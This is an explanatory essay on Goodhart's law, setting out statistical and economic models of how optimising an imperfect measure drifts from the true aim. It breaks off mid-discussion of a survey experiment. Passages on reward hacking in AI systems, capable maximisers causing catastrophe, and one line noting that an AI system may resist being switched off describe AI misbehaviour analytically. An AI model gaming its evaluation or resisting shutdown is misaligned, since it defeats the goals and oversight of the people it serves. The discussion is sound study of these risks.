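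Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) explain that an experiment overstates the effect of a change if the company uses the same data to choose the change and to report its effect. The company can avoid this by running a new experiment on the chosen change, or by multiplying each score by k if it knows the variances, which it usually has to estimate from past experiments.

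Multiplying by k removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice if every option has the same k. Estimating the true value from the score can change the choice if the error has an unusual distribution. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a true value with variance 1 and a measure that is always either 10 too high or 10 too low. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means 2, so the option with the lower score is almost certainly better.

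Choosing by the measure can do harm even in this simple model if the alternative is to do nothing and most of the options are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) concerns language models that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one unit, and the test has an error with a standard deviation of one unit. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the test overstates its effect by 1.53 units on average, so it looks like a gain of about half a unit. Anyone who keeps every change that scores above zero will accumulate harmful changes like this one, so the threshold should be higher when most proposals are bad.

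### Four ways the link can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the effect in the last section *regressional*. Choosing by a measure also selects for its error. For example, a coach who picks a basketball team by height alone will get better players than average, but not as good as their height would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

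In their second variant, *extremal*, selection pushes the options into a range where the measure relates to the aim differently than people had observed. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. If so, someone who has learned how much damage to expect at each reading will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. Sled C is another example, because the miners had learned that faster sleds bring more ore by watching only sleds with sturdy runners.

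In the *causal* variant, the chooser changes the measure directly, but the measure was correlated with the aim for some reason other than affecting it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Carrying one doesn't cause even the lightest shower, whereas the gauge fails only in extreme winds.

The *adversarial* variant is the only one of the four that requires another agent. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Other examples include gaming a measure and banks moving business out of the deposits that monetary authorities were counting. Regressional and extremal effects require only someone choosing among options, and causal effects only someone who intervenes.

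Demski and Garrabrant add that the variants tend to appear at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. This may be true of the searches through computer programs that they have in mind, since a program sophisticated enough to exploit the measure will probably turn up only in a very large search. It seems less true of people, since a bounty was enough to lead the cobra breeders to exploit the measure.

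### When the top scores are mostly error

The reassuring result for normal variables depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose 10,000 people sit an entrance test. Their ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test measures it perfectly, except that a clerk mistakenly adds 10 points to one paper in 1,000.

| Admitted | Papers with the mistake | Average ability |
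|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Top 1,000 | 10 | 1.74 |
| Top 100 | 10 | 2.43 |
| Top 10 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation between score and ability is 0.95, higher than for almost any real test. The college does well if it admits the top 100, but if it admits only the top ten, it gets ten people of average ability who ranked that high because of the clerk's mistake.

If the college admitted only the top scorer, it would do better again, because the mistakes are all the same size, so the most able of the ten comes first. But if the clerk could also make mistakes of 100 or 1,000 points, the top scorer would be the person with the biggest mistake.

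The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. Among normal values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 also exceed 5. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, for every t above zero, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

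*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on GreaterWrong, explains why the distribution of the error matters by comparing ways a very high score can arise. Suppose an option scores 8. If the aim and the error are both normal with variance 1, a score made of 4 from each is about nine million times as likely as one made of 8 from the error and nothing from the aim, so hard selection still finds good options. If the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴ instead, the score made entirely of error is nearly 200 times as likely as the even split, and most of the score is error.

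*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of both results, assuming independence. In the paper's model, the chooser sets a threshold and accepts any option that scores above it.

- Suppose that as t rises, the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t. Normal errors satisfy this. If there is also no upper limit on how good an option can be, the expected aim rises without limit as the chooser raises the threshold.
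- Suppose instead that the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition) and that its tail is heavier than the aim's by more than a factor proportional to t. The expected aim then falls back to the average for all options.

In the second case, selection does no better than picking at random. Independence ensures that it also does no worse. A better option can pass the threshold with a smaller error, so it is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

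### Five combinations of aim and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether the measure still distinguishes better options from worse ones among those that have already scored well. They calculate the correlation between M and G within a top fraction of the scores as that fraction shrinks. They call a Goodhart effect *weak* if this correlation falls to about zero and *strong* if it becomes negative. Their main results under independence are below. "Uniform" means that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a "power law" is a heavy tail that falls as a power of x, like the 1/x³ above.

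| Aim | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average aim among top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform | Exponential | Exactly zero past a certain point | Levels off |
| Uniform | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the aim's | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |
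| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than the aim's | Turns negative | Rises, then falls back |

In the first row, stricter selection by the measure weakens its correlation with the aim among the selected options, but their average aim keeps rising. If both variances are 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all options, 0.30 within the top 1% by the measure and 0.22 within the top 0.01%. The average aim is 1.9 in the top 1% and 2.8 in the top 0.01%.

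The exponential error in the second row is on the border between light and heavy tails. Once the threshold is above 1, even the best option needs a positive error to pass. Raising the threshold further then reduces every option's chance of passing by the same proportion, so the mix of good and bad options among those that pass stops changing. With an error that averages 0.1, the average aim stays at 0.90 however high the threshold goes.

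The negative correlations are more surprising. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5. An option with an aim of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and one with an aim of 0 needs at least 10. With a power law, the higher the minimum error, the more the errors above it exceed it on average. The two options average 16 and 16.7 when they pass, so among accepted options the worse one tends to score higher.

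*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies these results to AI, describes further optimisation in the strong case as actively harmful. It is harmful compared with stopping earlier, but not compared with choosing at random, because the independence assumption still holds.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb that people shouldn't select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and aim. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest allowed fraction is roughly the top half. Taking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too strict as a general rule. Under it, the college with the careless clerk would admit the top 32%, whose average ability is about 1.1, even though the top 100 average 2.43. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where both tails follow power laws, the correlation turns negative only when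 the chooser takes about one option in four million, but the rule sets the limit at one in 256.

### When the error depends on the aim

Independence is often implausible. An ambitious plan may be both more likely to do a lot of good and harder to assess, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They also define four outcomes by what happens as the threshold on M rises:

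- *No Goodhart effect*: past some threshold, the correlation between M and G among the selected options stays positive, and the expected aim approaches its highest possible value.
- *Benign*: the correlation falls to zero, but the expected aim still approaches its highest possible value.
- *Weak*: the expected aim stays below some level that is short of its highest possible value.
- *Strong*: the expected aim approaches its lowest possible value.

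"Weak" and "strong" therefore describe the aim here, whereas in the 2024 paper they describe the correlation. A uniform aim with a power-law error was strong under the old definition but is only weak under the new one, because the expected aim falls back to one half, not zero. The new definitions also overlap. With normal variables, the correlation approaches zero but stays positive, so this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, satisfies the first two definitions as written.

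They first let G and ξ be jointly normal with a covariance of c. For high thresholds, the expected aim is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

The expected value of the aim still rises without limit as selection gets harder if the aim varies more than the error, but otherwise it can fall. For example, if the aim has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and selecting harder makes things worse. But the measure and the aim would then be negatively correlated across all the options, so anyone who checked a few ordinary cases would see that the measure was useless. If the aim and the error are jointly normal, a measure that works on ordinary options also works on extreme ones.

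Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. But their proof covers only the jointly normal case, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the broader claim. If a college's entrance exam marks very good and very bad candidates exactly but marks middling ones with normally distributed errors, nearly all the extremely high marks will go to middling candidates who were lucky. The average ability of the people admitted then stays bounded however high the college sets the pass mark, even though the errors have light tails and average zero for every candidate.

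When errors have heavy tails and depend on the aim, selecting by the measure can be far worse than choosing at random. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the aim is never negative and averages 1, and options with less of the aim tend to have larger errors. If the density of the error falls as 1/x³ from a minimum of 1, options that score above 20 deliver only about 1/400 on average, which is a strong effect in the new sense. A lighter tail makes the result worse. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, options that score above 20 deliver about 1/8,000, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence that the option is poor.

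El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the loss can be unlimited if the aim has no lower limit and the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Investment funds might be like this, since a fraudulent fund can report almost any return. In their example, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the aim, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem.

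Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, a method whose guarantee does not require independence. The chooser starts from a set of options he trusts and picks at random from the top fraction f, as ranked by the measure. If the measure overstates the trusted options by at most c on average, it overstates the chosen one by at most c/f on average, because at worst all the overstatement lies within the top fraction. The clerk's mistakes are an example of this worst case. They add 0.01 points per paper on average, so the bound is 1 point for the top 100 papers and 10 points for the top ten, and the average overstatement equals the bound in both groups. The rule protects the chooser only if he can estimate c, which requires some knowledge of the aim.

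### What the models assume

All these results assume that each option has a numerical value of G, even if no one can find it out. That number may not exist if people's values are still forming. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that separating out the error may be artificial, but describes the separation as fairly natural.

Even if the true score exists, people usually can't observe the tail of the error, because they would have to check the aim for the highest-scoring options, which are rare. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem with reward models, programs that score a language model's answers. They could see only the scores, which mostly looked light-tailed, so they inferred that the errors probably were too. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had found that true quality eventually fell as scores rose, which can't happen if the aim and the error are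 normal and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in such models probably depend on the aim, though they accept that a better search might find heavy tails.

The models also assume a fixed set of options with settled scores, whereas builders who compete on speed keep making new kinds of sled. Choosing an option can also change the people it affects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what he has already seen. The measure is accurate about his original taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the aim have a correlation of 0.8. The version that scores highest on the measure, with 61,099, scores only 986 on the aim, while another version scores 56,539 on the aim. They don't claim that this toy example shows what happens in practice, but testing on old data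 would miss this kind of drift.

The chooser in these models sets a threshold and takes what passes. Real builders shave a runner, time the sled and shave it again, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes a similar point that training AI systems isn't simply filtering. Many of the theorems also describe only what happens as the threshold rises without limit. A committee with fifty candidates may never reach the point where selection stops helping, while the college reached it at one applicant in a thousand, and neither can use the theorems to find that point. The models also don't include a budget, so they leave out the errors that arise when raising the score uses up resources needed elsewhere.

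## Models of what happens to features the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine an incomplete goal and limited resources to pursue it. Nothing in the model is random, and the measure is exactly right about the features it counts, so its only fault is leaving others out.

The model has four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value, such as health or beauty. More of any feature is better.
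- A cost function rises with every feature, and only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible.
- Each feature has a lower bound, which is the worst level it can reach.
- The aim rises with every feature. The measure rises with every feature it counts, but it doesn't count all of them.

The machine changes the world step by step, passing only through possible states, until the measure is as high as it can go. The model doesn't specify the route.

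Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. They want to maximise the sum of the four, but the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

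Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16 (these values are invented). The squares add up to 80, which is below the limit of 100, so the system can raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each without lowering the other two. This brings the total to 19.5. To raise revenue and engagement further, the system has to lower diversity and well-being. The total still rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the measure is highest when revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which gives a total of only 14.1.

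### Why the unmeasured features fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles on a state, every unmeasured feature is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the process could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a measured feature, so it would not yet have settled.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The measure stays the same, because it doesn't count the feature.
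2. The cost falls, because cost rises with every feature. There is now something left to spend.
3. Spend it on a feature that the measure does count. The measure rises.

The measure therefore wasn't at its highest in the original state, so the machine would have kept going. The argument holds however much people value the lost feature and however small the gain in the measure.

The model relies on every feature competing for the same resources. Hungry pupils find it hard to concentrate, so a school judged only on test scores still has a reason to feed them, whereas in the model it could always cancel the meals and turn the savings into higher scores. Similarly, a sled needs some strength to reach the second post and get a time, so builders who care only about speed would still leave it some strength.

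### A two-feature example

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a simpler example with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. The aim is to maximize x + y. A state is possible if x and y are both at least 0 and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each further unit of a feature therefore uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before.

The aim, x + y, is highest when x and y each use half of the limit of 20. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the aim is about 6.64. If people maximise x alone because beauty, y, is hard to measure, y falls to 0. That still uses 1 of the 20, because 2^0 = 1, which leaves 2^x = 19. Both x and the aim are then about 4.25.

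Suppose people start from (3, 3), first raise x as far as they can without lowering y, and then trade y for x.

| x (the measure) | y | x + y (the aim) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The measure improves at every step, but the aim improves only at the first step. Giving up the last unit of y raises x by just 0.08.

Someone who starts from (3, 3) ends up 1.75 worse off. Someone who starts from (2, 2), where the aim is 4, ends up 0.25 better off. But on the same kind of route they would have passed through (4, 2), where the aim is 6, and then lost most of that gain by the end.

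Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the aim's value in the best possible state minus its value where the measure is highest, a difference of 2.40 here. The *actual proxy loss* is the aim's value at the start minus its value where the measure is highest, a difference of 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2). People should work out the whole aim and maximise it instead of the measure if doing so uses up less value than the ideal loss of 2.40.

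### How bad the result can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem identifies when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It depends on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*: for every number u, the set of states that respect the cost limit and give the aim a value of at least u is compact. Such a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must break the cost limit or bring the aim below u. The condition does not take the features' lower bounds into account.

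By the theorem, Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete measure brings the aim down to any given level or below whenever the lower bound of an unmeasured feature is low enough.

Neth's example shows how the proof works when u = 4 and y can go below zero. Among the states where the aim is at least 4, the highest possible x is about 4.26, with y at about −0.26. If y can fall any further, x can rise above 4.26, but every state with x that high has an aim below 4. People who keep raising x must therefore end up with an aim below 4. If y could fall to −10, they would gain another 0.07 of x, finishing with x at 4.32 and an aim of −5.68.

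Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that no single limit on the possible damage holds for every set of bounds a problem might have. They describe the eventual outcome as unboundedly undesirable, which is too strong for any particular case, because the outcome can't be worse than having every feature at its lower bound.

Neth's main objection is that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why maximising a measure does harm. It is too weak because it can hold when no harm occurs, as in his example, where people who start from (2, 2) end up better off because y can't fall below 0.

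Compactness is too strong a condition because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose the aim is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) instead of x + y. The new aim always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks the states in the same order. People would still prefer (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and maximising x would still take them from the first to the second. But the aim is now at least 0 in every state, so for u = 0 the set in the condition includes every state within the cost limit. That set has no lower bound, so Compactness fails.

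The theorem still holds despite the second criticism, since losses can't be unlimited if the aim has a minimum. But the criticism shows that Compactness can't be the general reason measures fail, because rewriting the same preferences on another scale can change whether Compactness holds.

### Neth's two conditions

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every possible state that maximises the aim, at least one unmeasured feature is above its lower bound.
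- **Actual Balance**: some unmeasured feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and the starting state is better than every possible state in which that feature is at its lower bound.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the measure can't lead to the best state, because it drives every unmeasured feature to its lower bound. People may still end up better off than they started, but if Actual Balance holds, they end up worse off. In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, since y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds only if the aim's value starts above 4.25, so it holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

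Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best state is at least as good as the starting state, which is better than any state where the important feature is at its lower bound. The feature must therefore be above its lower bound in the best state.

Also, neither condition requires anyone to specify how much more people value one state than another. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against the starting one.

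Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. Under Actual Balance, however, no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. Neth finds this plausible because there is often some reason for the way things are. It is less plausible for a department that already publishes almost nothing of interest, and people who want drastic changes usually think their institution is in a similar state.

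Actual Balance is also a stronger condition than the conclusion needs. It is enough for the starting state to be better than every possible state in which *all* the unmeasured features are at their lower bounds. Suppose a town has two bridges and judges its council only on the state of the roads. Losing one bridge might be worth it for better roads, but losing both would cut the town off. Neither bridge satisfies Actual Balance, because the town could lose either one and still be better off than it is today. But the council would neglect both, leaving the town worse off.

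Even this weaker condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the first theorem has already shown that maximising the measure leads to such a state. The condition is still useful because people can check it. They can't measure the features they left out, but they can ask whether the highest achievable score would be worth having if all of those features were as bad as possible.

### Changing the measure or stopping

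Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to hold the unmeasured features fixed, so that any gain in the measure is also a gain in the aim. In the two-feature example, someone who starts from (3, 3) and keeps y at 3 reaches an aim of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. But this requires people to protect features they may not be able to measure or even list.

The second approach is to keep changing the measure. This can't help if the machine is wasteful, because it might destroy much of an unmeasured feature for a tiny gain in the score before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the best policy in that worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. They therefore assume that the machine lowers unmeasured features only as much as necessary to raise the score.

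They define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much the aim gains for each unit of cost spent on the feature. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, y has four times the sensitivity of x. If the measure counts the features with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the measure will also increase the aim. After the machine makes a small change, people can recalculate the sensitivities and update the measure.

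Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If the measure always counts the most and the least sensitive features, and everything else stays fixed, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. The measure has to include the least sensitive features so that the machine can take resources from them.

Neth points out that this requires people to measure each feature at some point and to know how much it contributes to the aim. If they could do that, they would hardly need an incomplete measure. He also considers using several measures at once, which helps but still leaves out anything nobody can measure.

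His own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", needs less information. People choose the best measure they can find and start to raise it. They only have to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good things are. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better measure and start again. Someone who did this from (2, 2) could stop at (4, 2), with an aim of 6 instead of 4.25. The method doesn't guarantee improvement, since a bad measure may do harm from the first step, but it limits the damage.

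Neth acknowledges that it can be hard to know even whether a policy is helping or doing harm. The harm may be delayed, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the policy is helping. An institution may have legal reasons to continue, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Still, he thinks stopping is a plausible remedy in public policy. It seems most useful where the harm is quick and visible, which is also where people are most likely to have noticed that they were using the wrong measure.

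Neth thinks the model explains why value capture is often bad, and he extends the criticism to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, whose metrics he regards as incomplete. The model supports this only for people who optimize a fixed metric as far as possible. A charity that uses cost per life saved to compare a few programmes is usually far from doing so.

### An employee with several tasks

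Employers have the same problem, but they can choose how strongly to reward the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to teach the basic skills on the tests.

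In the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer's benefit is B(t₁, t₂), and the effort costs the employee C(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure the first task, though with a random error of variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus α for each measured unit. The employer can't measure the second task at all. The employee dislikes risk to a degree r, so he wants compensation if luck affects his pay. If it is best for him to do some of both tasks, the best reward is

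α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of further effort on each task rises as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other.

The second task earns the employee nothing extra, so he does it only for as long as he is happy to. If he puts one more unit of effort into the first task, he cuts his effort on the second by C₁₂/C₂₂. The numerator is therefore the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk.

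Suppose an extra hour of teaching basic skills is worth 3 to a school, an extra hour of other teaching is worth 4, and the scores contain no error. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Other teaching displaced by an extra hour on basic skills | Best reward per hour |
|---|---|
| −0.5 hours (it makes other teaching easier) | 5 |
| None | 3 |
| 0.5 hours | 1 |
| 0.75 hours | 0 |
| 0.9 hours | −0.6 |

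Economists call two tasks *substitutes* if effort on one makes the other harder, and *complements* if it makes the other easier. If the tasks are complements, the school should pay teachers more for higher scores than the basic skills alone are worth. If they are close substitutes, it should ideally pay teachers less when scores are higher. But teachers could easily lower scores on purpose, so in practice the best policy would be not to tie pay to scores.

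Paying the full value of the measured task can be worse than not rewarding it at all. With a quadratic cost function, the simplest kind, the loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best reward. If the best reward is 1 and the task's full value is 3, paying the full value causes four times the loss of paying nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also study the extreme case where the employee cares only about how much attention he gives in total. Any reward for one task, however small, then makes him give that task all his attention. They use this to explain why contracts for home improvements rarely penalise delays, though delays are common and disruptive. A builder can finish on time by being careless, and homeowners find it hard to measure care. If a job done without any care is worthless, a fixed price is best. Commercial contracts often do penalise delays, and Holmstrom and Milgrom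 argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners change their plans so often that a deadline would mean little.

Their result depends on people doing some work without an incentive. A builder who takes some pride in his work will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed price and divide them as the homeowner asks. If he would do nothing without an incentive, a fixed price would get the homeowner neither speed nor care. The argument for weak incentives is therefore stronger for teachers who like teaching than for people who dislike everything about their job.

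Employers can also separate the tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and should tie the first worker's pay more closely to measured performance. One teacher could teach basic skills and be paid by results while another taught higher-level thinking for a fixed salary. This wouldn't work if pupils learned to think by practising the basic skills, because nobody could then separate the two jobs.

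As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. They also compare fast-food restaurants. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales, whereas the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. They argue that this is because the franchisee also owns the business and loses money if he runs it down. These patterns fit the model, but the companies may have had other reasons for them. A factory experiment provides a more direct test.

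### Where the assumptions differ

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places both models in the principal-agent framework, in which one party designs rewards for another using imperfect measures. The models differ in what happens to unmeasured work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine keeps raising the measure until it can't go any higher, and gives no weight to anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee stops when more effort isn't worth the pay, and may still do some unmeasured work because he likes it.

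Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, connect the two cases. In their model of an AI system, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the system's behaviour. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities of its work, with diminishing returns on each.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation counts only one of them, at its true value. Total value is highest when effort is split equally. If λ is 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort and total value is 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, the unmeasured quality gets 1% of the effort and the loss is 23%. The unmeasured quality falls to zero, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, only as λ approaches 1, and the loss is then 29%.

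Wang and Huang describe this distortion as inevitable, whatever the training method. But like Minimal Balance, their claim compares the system with an ideal one, not with one that nobody evaluated. A system that loses 5% to an incomplete evaluation might still be much better than an unevaluated one. Their model also fixes total effort, so it leaves out the main reason for rewarding people, which is to get them to do more.

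In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) limit how much information the measure contains about what the designer wants, without assuming that it omits any particular feature. They show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises such a measure will tend to produce a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. For example, a coding system that acts at random on an electricity grid's software probably couldn't get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The paper also shows that limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, which resembles stopping at (4, 2). Like Neth's method, this requires someone to know what that amount is.

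### When leaving something out is harmless

In some cases, the omitted feature would be at its lower bound even if the true aim were maximised. Neth gives an example where the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the aim is x + 2y and the measure is y. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to the aim. If neither feature can fall below zero, maximising y leads to (0, 5), which is also the best state even though people value x.

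Omitting a feature also does little harm if the lower bound on that feature is high enough. Suppose a rule in the original two-feature example stops y from falling below 3. Maximising x then gives an aim of 6.58, and raising the bound to 3.32 gives the best possible state. An inspector who can only say whether the omitted feature is acceptable can therefore make it much safer to maximise the measure, provided the inspector knows what to check. It is often easier to check that a building meets a minimum standard than to say how good it is.

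Complementary features are the most favourable case, because people can't raise the measured feature without the unmeasured one. Pursuing the measure then protects both, as with the school that feeds its pupils. The protection may end at higher scores, since a school that already feeds its pupils well can gain little by feeding them better.

Omissions that are safe whatever anyone does are much rarer. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a measure *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the aim. The paper shows that just leaving some terms out of the aim usually fails to produce an unhackable measure. If an AI system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, a measure that ranks behaviours differently from the aim can be unhackable only if either the measure or the aim gives every behaviour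 the same value.

The result is less restrictive if the system has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable measures then always exist. Speed is such a measure for miners who own only sleds A and B, because the faster sled also delivers more ore, but it becomes hackable when somebody builds sled C.

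## Experiments on people who work to a measure

The employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects unmeasured work only because of how he is paid, whereas the sled builders stopped thinking about strength altogether. In an experiment, the researcher controls what participants know and earn, and so should be able to tell whether they have forgotten the aim or are just responding to the pay.

### Answering an easier question

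People judge how far away a mountain is partly by how blurred it looks. This usually works, but they overestimate the distance on foggy days and underestimate it on clear ones. They can see whether it is foggy and could allow for it, but mostly they don't. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used this example in his 2002 Nobel lecture (Kahneman 2018) to explain *attribute substitution*, an idea he developed with Shane Frederick. Someone who has to judge one quality instead judges a related quality that comes to mind more easily and gives the result as his answer to the original question. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily he can think of some that did.

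People can substitute a measurable result for the outcome they care about in a single judgement, even when they have no target to meet or bonus to earn. Managers who use measures therefore probably make the same mistake at least sometimes.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea in 1973 with a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was clever, tidy-minded and not very interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky had deliberately made Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, so the two groups' answers had a correlation of −0.65.

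Another group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told them that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was at school, using tests of doubtful validity. The students should therefore have relied mainly on the size of each field. But their average likelihood rankings correlated at 0.97 with the other group's resemblance rankings. They apparently judged likelihood by resemblance, even though their training had taught them not to.

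Correlations between group averages are usually higher than correlations between individual answers, so the correlation of 0.97 doesn't mean that every student made the same substitution. But Kahneman points out that the average rankings were well spread out, which could only happen if the students largely agreed.

A better-known experiment described Linda, a former philosophy student who had campaigned for social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life, including that she was a bank teller and that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But 89% of those who ranked the statements by probability put the second higher, as did 85% of those who ranked them by resemblance.

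Perhaps these participants understood the question differently. Someone who sees both statements in one list might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the popular ranking reasonable. Kahneman accepts this kind of explanation for some cases, such as when a person asked who will win a basketball game thinks the question is which team is stronger. It works less well for Tom W., because it is hard to think of a meaning of "likely" that graduate students in psychology could have had in mind that would make the size of a field irrelevant.

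According to Kahneman, people rarely correct the mistake because they don't notice it. The easier answer is relevant and they feel confident in it, so they have little reason to question it. Reminders help somewhat. In one study, people made more use of group sizes when researchers told them to think like statisticians rather than like psychologists. In another, brief training in the logic of sets improved answers to a simple version of the Linda problem. This suggests that a builder who knows that sleds break may still need a reminder when he picks the fastest.

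### Dating and happiness

The Tom W. experiment used a description that the researchers wrote to mislead. A more ordinary case is a survey in which one question affects the answer to the next. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (1987) is an early report of a study that psychologists usually cite from 1988. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students at the University of Illinois how happy they were with life in general. In one experiment, they also asked 180 students how happy they were with their dating. In a second, they asked another 180 how many times a month they normally went on a date. The students in each experiment received the questions in one of three arrangements.

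| Arrangement of the questions | Correlation of life happiness with dating happiness | Correlation of life happiness with number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life first, then dating | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dating first, then life | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Dating first, after an introduction linking the two | 0.26 | 0.15 |

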